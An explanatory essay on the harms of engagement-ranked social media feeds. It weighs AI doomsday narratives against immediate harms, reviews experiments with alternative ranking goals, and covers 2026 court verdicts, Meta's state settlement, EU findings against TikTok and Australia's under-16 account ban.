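In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics of this kind argue that attention is limited, so each warning about extinction leaves less of it for harms that already exist.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content differed. Participants then rated several kinds of risk.

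Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they rated those harms slightly higher. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

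People in all the groups thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So the general public does not seem to be more concerned about catastrophe than about everyday harm, at least with AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public communication about AI, likewise report that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained campaigning. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

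These experiments tested the critics' claim in a form that was easy to reject, because survey respondents can rate every risk highly. Newspapers and foundations have to choose, since their space and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments also used immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results don't directly cover feeds and wellbeing.

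*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked for evidence outside surveys that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. It found the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk. This is somewhat reassuring, but both could have grown because interest in AI as a whole was growing. Attention to immediate harms might have grown faster if people had talked less about extinction.

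Concern about catastrophe more plausibly distracts from gradual harm within the small group of people who choose careers or make grants according to which problem is largest. An interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, which doesn't make it the greatest risk. But researchers may also work on catastrophe because they have weighed the risks and think it matters more.

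### The case for putting catastrophe first

A good reason to give catastrophe priority is that nobody can correct an extinction afterwards, whereas Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it, and asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks.

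Harms short of extinction can also be irreversible, though. A girl who spends three years hating her body doesn't get those years back, even though the company can change its feed in an afternoon.

Vendrov and Nixon tried to quantify the comparison in a 2019 post. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year. If better-aligned recommendations would make that time 1% better, people lose a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) annually to the current ones, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. For the risk from advanced AI, they used a figure 3,000 times as large, 3 billion QALYs a year, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

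Despite this gap, they recommended working on recommender systems, partly because far more of the problem seemed solvable. They thought doubling the roughly 100 people working on it might solve most of it within a few years. They also guessed that the same work would reduce the risk from advanced AI by 0.01% to 0.1%, worth another 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year. On these figures the two benefits are about equal, although the post's summary table scores the benefit for advanced AI higher. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

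People now spend about 16 billion hours a day on social media. At the same 1%, the loss would be 6.7 million QALYs a year, or 670 million over a century. Suppose that an AI catastrophe killed 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left to live, for a loss of 320 billion years. The catastrophe would then be the larger expected harm if its probability over the century were more than:

670 million ÷ 320 billion = 0.2%

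In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to something like human extinction. At that probability, catastrophe would be about 24 times as important as the harm from feeds, even without counting future generations.

But the 1% is a guess, and Vendrov and Nixon thought the true harm could be 100 times larger or smaller. If it were 100 times larger, the threshold would be 21% and feeds would be a bigger problem than catastrophe. The experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram suggest the harm is smaller than that, at least for adults.

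Which problem the next person should work on depends on how much difference they can make, as well as on the size of each problem. A researcher who changes a feed can test whether people feel better. It is much harder to find out whether a piece of safety research has made extinction less likely, although the benefit could be enormous.

Rohin, the commenter who had questioned the evidence of harm, thought the post's main argument also failed on its own terms. He argued that someone mainly worried about advanced AI should do whatever most reduces that risk, and he doubted that working on recommender systems would do so. Another commenter objected that the problem is political, since the algorithms already do what their creators want.

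Commenters also disagreed about whether people were neglecting the problem. One thought it had already had "a huge amount of attention", so a newcomer would add little. Another had discussed it with journalists, health workers, AI safety researchers and others, and said almost all of them admitted after half an hour that they had overlooked it. Both could be right, since by 2019 newspapers had written a lot about Facebook and addiction, while Vendrov and Nixon estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on making recommendations serve users better.

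### Coverage of children and named victims

Judging by the amount of coverage, the public has noticed social media harm, but mainly harm to children. In September 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about depression and self-harm. Her name and photograph appeared in newspapers around the world, and her father became a leading campaigner for Britain's Online Safety Act. There is no comparable story about the millions of adults whose mood might improve by 0.06 standard deviations if they left Facebook.

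This is roughly what the psychological research predicts. A named child is easier to picture than a statistic, and a child's death causes dread, while a slightly worse average mood doesn't. A death is also an event, with a date and an inquest, so a reporter can cover it and a database can record it.

But unbiased editors might produce the same coverage. A death is far worse than a bad mood. Children are also less able than adults to judge risks, and the law protects them from many things that adults may choose. Some evidence suggests that young people are more vulnerable as well, since leaving Instagram seemed to help young women most.

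Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing coverage of harms that are equally serious but differ in whether they have a recognisable victim. Facebook is a possible test case. In the 2020 experiment, people over 35 gained more from leaving it than younger people did, so if coverage followed the evidence, there should be many articles about Facebook's effects on middle-aged users.

The emphasis on children also influences what governments ask for. Meta's settlement restricts teenagers' use of its apps, but those rules don't help a 45-year-old who scrolls until two in the morning, even if the same ranking system is keeping both teenagers and adults awake.

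## What happens when the ranking goal is changed

A company can replace its engagement score at any time. Stray and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a recommender system always needs some objective, so anyone who objects to engagement has to say what the system should optimise instead. Researchers and companies have tried survey answers about posts, users' stated preferences, quality ratings, approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and chronological order. Each needs different data, and each can become a faulty metric too. Most published experiments were designed to improve politics or bring people back to the app, and very few to make users happier.

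### Asking people about posts

As YouTube does with its star ratings, a company can ask a random sample of people about a video they have just seen and use their answers to predict what everyone else would say. It then adds the prediction to the score:

new score = engagement score + w × P(satisfied)

Suppose a prank video has an engagement score of 0.30 and a 40% chance of satisfying the viewer, while a cooking lesson has a score of 0.24 and a 70% chance. If w, the weight on satisfaction, is 0.1, the prank ranks first, with 0.34 against 0.31. If w is 0.3, the lesson ranks first, with 0.45 against 0.42. The two tie when w is 0.2. The company can't determine from the survey which weight to use.

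Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts. The main difficulty is getting enough answers. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which reports on the non-profit's 2020 workshop, notes that people don't open an app to fill in questionnaires, and that they answer less often if a company asks too much. It suggests paying a panel of users for regular feedback. With so few answers, predictions of users' responses can be poor. At one platform, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation.

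Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports better results from a model that predicts how well people will say a short video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with about 48% of the matches picked by Meta's older rules and 63% of those picked by the new model. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

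This is good evidence that a survey can improve a feed without reducing engagement. But a video can match someone's interests and still be bad for them. A girl with an eating disorder might truthfully answer that diet videos match her interests "a great deal".

The wording of the question matters too. Participants at the Cunningham workshop said that "worth your time" is a low bar, and that people almost always choose 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between.

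A company can also choose a survey question because the answers predict engagement. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions using almost 200,000 responses from users of a large platform. The researchers preferred to ask how likely people were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, because the answers best predicted whether those people came back the next day. When the platform added predicted answers to its ranking, engagement, retention and content quality all improved over a 14-day test.

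People's answers to this question had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time, so it partly reflects satisfaction. However, someone who can't stop opening the app could also honestly answer "very likely". The paper's subtitle refers to "Long-Term User Value", but its test of that value is whether people return the next day, so the survey serves here as a better way to predict engagement.

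### Letting people choose

Explicit preferences can come from settings, buttons or a questionnaire. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that ranks posts by the values they express, such as achievement or humility. In one study, the researchers surveyed people about their personal values and ranked their feeds to match. In another, people set a slider for each value, because what they want to see may differ from what they value in life. For example, someone can care about achievement but be tired of reading about other people's promotions.

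Platform staff told Partnership on AI that only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjust such controls, so the default setting matters a great deal. An internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote reports that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The other 65% switched the counts back on, so people who ignore a setting may still have a preference about it.

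Buttons for dismissing posts give a company more data. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would click the X in the corner of a post. Using the predictions in ranking cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10% and raised the share of posts people called worth their time by 3.3%. But people also report or block posts to hurt their opponents, so some platforms limit the influence of these signals.

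*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that stated preferences can't simply replace behaviour, because people often know what they like without knowing why. It recommends using both. Ranking by stated preferences can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets people most wanted to see, the tweets were less angry, but fewer came from the other political side.

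Still, asking people what they would ideally want shows some promise. In an experiment with 6,488 people, researchers recommended items based either on people's actual preferences or on the preferences they wished they had. The second kind of recommendation got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received it felt better off, thought they had spent their time better and were willing to pay more. That result might favour a subscription service, but might not favour one funded by advertising.

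### Rating quality

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results, YouTube predicts which videos are "sensationalistic tabloid content", and Facebook has checked how many visitors reach a website without coming through Facebook. Companies can use such scores to promote good posts or demote bad ones.

A publisher can also set the mix of topics it wants. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, adjust each article's predicted chance of a click by:

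adjustment = desired share of the topic ÷ current share of the topic

If editors want crime stories to make up 10% of recommendations and the system gives them 20%, the adjustment halves the score of every crime story. The researchers tested this on records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Moving towards the editors' usual mix slightly improved predictions of what readers had clicked on, while moving towards equal shares for every topic generally made them worse. Since the test used past clicks, it can't show how readers would react to the new mix.

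Quality scores fail when they measure something that often accompanies quality instead of quality itself. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues planned to use a classifier meant to detect nuance, but dropped it because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform rewarded that score, people would soon learn to write longer comments.

### Approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people value even though they usually disagree with one another. X uses a version of it in Community Notes, which selects fact-checks written by users. A simple way to calculate a bridging score is to take the lower of two groups' ratings:

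bridging score = min(rating by Democrats, rating by Republicans)

An attack on Republicans might get 5 from Democrats and 1 from Republicans, for an average of 3 and a bridging score of 1. A post about repairing a local bridge might get 3 from both groups, so its average and bridging score are both 3. It ranks above the attack because its bridging score is higher.

To calculate the score, a platform needs to know which users tend to disagree and what each of them approves of. Facebook found in 2020 that comments approved by a politically diverse audience were of much higher quality than comments popular with only one side. Outside researchers usually lack such data on users and may ask a language model to guess each group's rating, which adds another source of error.

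Agreement is also a proxy. Democrats and Republicans can both like a false story, and an important complaint from a small minority may never win broad approval. Writers who want to reach more people might also avoid divisive subjects. Posts that both parties enjoy can still keep people up as late as any others.

### Ordering by time

A chronological feed needs only a list of the accounts someone follows and the time of each post. It removes predicted engagement from the ranking, but it rewards people for posting often. An account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty places in the feed, even if the posts are dull.

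Companies have tested this alternative more than any other. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, with nearly 2 million accounts active each day, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people in such groups spend much less time on the service and are less likely to come back, even after months or years. The public results are:

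| Platform | Length of test | Change with a chronological or nearly chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, internal test | 10 days | Time spent fell by 3% and was still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell by 20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell by 10% |
| Twitter, group begun in 2016 | Years | People saw about 38% fewer posts a day |

In the 2020 experiments, removing the ranking also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary ranking used quality scores as well as predicted engagement, so removing it took away some protections.

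The average may hide variation. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed reduced engagement overall but increased it in about a third of months. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an audit of Twitter, found that the ranked timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but users' perceptions changed less than their feeds did.

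Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one and the reverse. They paid American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

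Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and shifted their political opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching people the other way had no detectable political effect, and engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance. Neither switch changed wellbeing or affective polarisation (how much more people like their own party than the other).

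Turning ranking on had a political effect but turning it off didn't. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. Experiments that turn ranking off can therefore miss effects that it has already had. They could miss effects on wellbeing in the same way, although turning ranking on didn't change wellbeing either. That comparison included only about 1,200 people, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as those in the large deactivation studies.

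### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A narrower change keeps the ranked feed but moves particular posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of an experiment with 1,256 users of X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to compromise. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising and made up about 11% of what people saw.

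After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension changed people's feeds for seven days. It pushed polarising posts further down for one group and added more of them for another, and each group had its own comparison group. Most participants didn't notice any effect on their experience.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, though they didn't test whether the changes lasted.

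Anger temporarily fell by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and sadness by almost 4. These drops appeared only in answers people gave inside the feed, so the changed feed seems to have made reading X slightly more pleasant without improving how people felt over the week.

The researchers found no significant change in engagement, but this doesn't prove that engagement was unaffected. People in the comparison group liked 4.96% of the posts they saw, while those who saw fewer polarising posts liked 4.15%. Chance could explain this difference, but if it is real, the share of posts people liked fell by about a sixth. Companies care about changes of less than 1%, which an experiment of this size can't detect.

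### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment with 9,386 Americans. They invited other researchers to propose rankings, had an expert panel judge the entries, and selected three. They added two simpler ones of their own. A browser extension applied one of these five rankings, or none, to each participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds between September 2024 and February 2025.

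| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
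| Add News | Added news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics |

The researchers had planned in advance to combine the five rankings and compare them with the ordinary feeds. The combined results were:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
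| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD (slightly worse) |
| Wellbeing | No detectable change |

The fall in polarisation is small. It includes a 1.5-degree drop in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for decades, so this reverses about two and a half years of growth. A company could also keep such a ranking running indefinitely.

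Chance is a possible explanation, because polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If a study tests ten independent outcomes and nothing has really changed, the probability of at least one result significant at the 5% level is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect is close to the one in the Piccardi experiment, which makes it more believable.

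The index of experiences combined questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively in the past two weeks. Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD). Add News also reduced polarisation the most (0.044 SD). A ranking can therefore reduce polarisation while making the platform less pleasant to use. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarisation by almost as much (0.042 SD) without a clear decline in experiences, so the two goals don't always conflict.

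To measure wellbeing, the researchers asked how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. They found no effect, but only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. People qualified if they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so a participant could have done most of their scrolling during the six months on unchanged feeds.

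Piccardi and colleagues describe another limit of browser extensions in their guide to these experiments. Researchers can easily reorder only the posts that the platform has already selected, and it may have selected them for engagement. The challenge got around this in three of its rankings by adding posts from elsewhere. But it changed only the participants' feeds, so friends and influencers had no reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues plausibly expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform changed everyone's feed, but nobody outside a platform can test this.

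### Does a better goal cost engagement?

Some reformers hope that better goals won't reduce engagement, because people eventually return to a feed they like. Several results support this. Meta's survey model raised both satisfaction and engagement, and the challenge's rankings raised time on X. Sigerson and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment in which more varied homepage recommendations increased the number of people who watched something each day, and the effect grew over more than four months. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people searched harder for the same information at first but gradually came back less often.

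But chronological feeds reduced time spent by 10% to 20% at Meta, and hiding toxic posts reduced time on Facebook by 9% in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. If Meta's advertising revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a 10% drop across its apps would cost the company about $6 billion a quarter.

The cases that companies publish probably understate what they lose by ranking for better goals. Meta wrote that every use of its survey model in ranking had improved its most important measures of retention. A model that made people happier but less likely to return might never have been deployed, and Meta would have had little reason to write about it.

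The increase on X is also inconsistent, because one of the five rankings, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X. Stray and colleagues still take the increase as evidence that X's own ranking doesn't maximise use, so there is room to improve society and profits together.

Companies that seek profit can still make serious changes to their ranking. Many participants at the Cunningham workshop had found that quality scores tend to be lower for posts with high predicted engagement, yet most platforms give quality substantial weight. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. Companies make such changes partly to satisfy advertisers, regulators and the press, and partly because they expect better posts to keep people coming back. Several platforms said that predictions from at least one of their surveys were associated with long-term retention,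 although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

A company seeking profit may therefore still make changes that pay off later or protect its reputation. It is much less likely to make a change that benefits people by helping them permanently reduce their use of the product.

### Few experiments aimed at wellbeing

None of the large experiments above tested a ranking designed mainly to make people feel better, so it isn't surprising that wellbeing hardly changed. The challenge was mainly about polarisation, Gauthier and colleagues studied political opinions, and Meta's survey models were designed to match people's interests and bring them back.

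Facebook justified its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" partly in terms of wellbeing. It surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the recent changes with a group that had gone without them for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were the same size, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. But the new score also rewarded long quarrels, so the result is weak evidence of what a better-designed goal could do.

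Participants at the Cunningham workshop reported that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment on wellbeing therefore has to be very large or concentrate on the people with the most to gain.

Concentrating on the users who are most affected may be more practical. A 1% improvement on average could be a 10% improvement for a tenth of users and no improvement for the rest. Singh and colleagues described in 2021 how YouTube's recommender could show less unhealthy content to the 5% of users who see the most of it. A platform could do something similar for people who often stay on later than they meant to. It would have to check that they slept more, because the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied kept people up.

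## Courts, regulators and limits on design

Courts and regulators can require changes that a company seeking profit would not make. In 2026, American courts and the European Commission shifted their focus from individual posts to the design of social media apps. The American cases have mostly limited when and for how long teenagers can use an app, and have not changed how it ranks content.

### From posts to design

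In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what other people post on their services. If a girl sees hundreds of diet videos on Instagram and develops an eating disorder, she usually can't sue Meta for hosting them.

Lawyers got around this by suing over features instead of posts. They argue that infinite scroll, autoplay and late-night notifications can keep a child awake whatever the posts are about. The states that sued Meta also used consumer protection law, alleging that the company had hidden what its own research found about depression, anxiety and body image (Fortune, 2026). That claim depends on what Meta told the public, not on what users posted. A columnist at Platformer had expected Section 230 or the First Amendment's free speech protections to defeat the lawsuit, but later observed that judges and juries have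 begun to accept the argument about design.

Design and content are hard to separate. Endless scrolling is tempting only if the posts are interesting, and ranking consists entirely of choosing posts. Plaintiffs therefore have a stronger case against a notification sent at 2 a.m. than against an engagement score. This makes ranking, which critics blame most, the hardest part of the feed to challenge in court.

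### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first case of its kind in favour of a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

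Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta maintains that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

Even if Meta paid the whole $6 million, it would earn that back in about 13 minutes. But there are thousands of similar lawsuits, and 3,000 awards of $6 million would total $18 billion.

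The verdict is a finding about one person, Kaley. The jury heard evidence about her life and had to find only that the apps were a substantial factor in her problems, not the sole cause. Most people who suffer diffuse harm could not bring such a case, because they can't show that a platform probably caused their own depression.

New Mexico took a legal route better suited to diffuse harm. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was also a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. He ordered it to pay another $567 million towards state programmes (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional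 $567 million*).

Biedscheid compared Facebook and Instagram to polluting factories, with psychological harm to children as the pollution. The comparison is apt because a state can act against a factory's pollution without proving that it caused a particular child's asthma.

*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order limits under-18s to 90 hours a month on Meta's apps, or about three hours a day. Meta must also hide like counts from them by default, display warnings, restrict its AI chatbots, and stop adults from messaging children they aren't connected to. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

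Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. He reasoned that other platforms use them too, so limiting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. By that logic, a lawsuit against one company could never change the features that plaintiffs complain about most.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Less than two weeks later, four states began the trial in Oakland, California, at which Arturo Béjar testified. On 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day after questioning lawyers about its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

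Meta will pay the money over ten years. The full amount comes to $1.71 billion a year, about 0.85% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Most of the restrictions also last ten years, and courts can enforce them. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* adds that individuals and school districts can still pursue their own lawsuits.

In the participating states, under-18s on Instagram and Facebook get these settings:

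| Feature | Setting for under-18s |
|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Prompts to take a break | After every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Barred |
| Feed | Personalised, unless the user chooses a chronological feed |
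| Autoplay | On, unless the user turns it off |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. Neither applies to direct messages, and videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count towards the two hours.

The night block is promising because it works without effort from a tired teenager. The prompts are less promising, given that sleep reminders backfired on the Chinese video platform. Hiding like counts did not make people feel better in Instagram's own trial.

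The two-hour limit will affect only fairly heavy users. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a day on social media, but only 0.9 hours on Instagram, compared with 1.9 on YouTube and 1.5 on TikTok.

The chronological feed is the only settlement term that changes the ranking, and teenagers have to choose it. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, who called this "a major missed opportunity" because few people change default settings. She also pointed out that the option covers only the home feed, and said she would have preferred to let users pick the topics and people they want to see.

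Three states did not join the settlement. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than what his state had won in court, which included a ban on romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors.

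### Why stricter limits depend on rivals

The settlement's second phase, which has tighter limits, takes effect only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent obligations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, they can do this by settling with the same states, becoming subject to equivalent laws, or agreeing voluntarily. The night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would be 60 minutes on each Meta app, up to 120 minutes in total. The California Attorney General describes this as a drop to one hour, but a teenager could still spend an hour on Instagram and another on Facebook each day.

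About $5 billion of the money also depends on Meta's rivals. Under the conditions described in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), YouTube and TikTok would have to adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and make matching payments to the states.

Meta may have had a financial reason to agree to pay more if its competitors accept the same rules. It argues that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another", and there is some evidence for this. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The extra $5 billion is $500 million a year, or about 0.25% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta would gain overall if equal limits on TikTok and YouTube protected more revenue than that.

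The clause therefore addresses the problem that stopped Biedscheid from restricting recommendations. It could also make the limits more useful to teenagers, since blocking Instagram at midnight won't help them sleep longer if they open TikTok instead. But the limits are separate, so a teenager with an hour each on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat could still scroll for five hours a day.

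Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the extra payment a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it. The states now have a financial reason to press Meta's rivals for similar terms. They may have less reason to seek different ones, such as a change in what the ranking optimises.

The rivals have been slow to join. On 28 August, Swift (2026) reported that YouTube, TikTok and Snap had still not responded. On 25 September, days before a trial was due to start, TikTok settled with Alabama alone. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) lists terms that closely resemble Meta's, including a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and an optional non-personalised feed. But Keller considers TikTok's commitments weak compared with Meta's.

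TikTok's deal also makes part of the payment conditional. Alabama receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok. But Meta's second phase requires far more than one rival's agreement with one state.

### The European Commission's findings against TikTok

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can act against a large platform that has failed to assess and reduce serious risks, including those to mental wellbeing. It doesn't have to prove that the platform injured any particular person. The Commission has issued two sets of preliminary findings that TikTok failed to assess and reduce such risks.

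The first, in February 2026, concerned what the European Commission calls addictive design: infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission argued that constant new videos can put users into "autopilot mode". It found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and doubted that its parental controls would work, because they demand time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, change its recommender system and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

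The second set of preliminary findings, issued on 6 November, dealt with rabbit holes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission thinks this can harm vulnerable adults as well as minors. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when choosing what to recommend.

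That demand goes further than anything in the American settlements because it would change the goal of the ranking itself. But TikTok would need a new goal, and likes, comments and surveys all have weaknesses too.

TikTok denies the allegations in both cases. In February it called the Commission's description of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless". The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can contest them or offer changes before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

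### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further than either by requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Since 10 December 2025, platforms that fail to do so have risked fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty.

In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for each of Australia's roughly 2 million children aged 10 to 15, and many of the accounts may have been duplicates or long unused. The figure shows that companies can act on a large scale when the law requires it, but not how many children stopped scrolling. News reports from the first weeks described children who had passed face scans meant to keep them out, and anyone can watch YouTube without an account.

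Effects on wellbeing will take longer to establish. The ban is the nearest thing yet to the experiment Felton wanted, in which everyone leaves at once, so nobody misses out on what their friends are doing. But it began on the same day across the whole country, so researchers have no random comparison group. They could compare changes among 15-year-olds with changes among 16-year-olds, who can keep their accounts. This comparison would understate the effect if older teenagers also lose interest once their younger friends have gone.

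### Free speech

Legal critics of Meta's settlement argue that the states used it to obtain restrictions they could not have imposed by law. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, calls this "jawboning", which means pressuring a company to restrict speech that the government may not restrict itself. According to the settlement, Meta agreed to it freely. But Meta had warned in a court filing that it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that legal experts thought such a sum unlikely or impossible. A much smaller penalty would still be a strong reason to settle.

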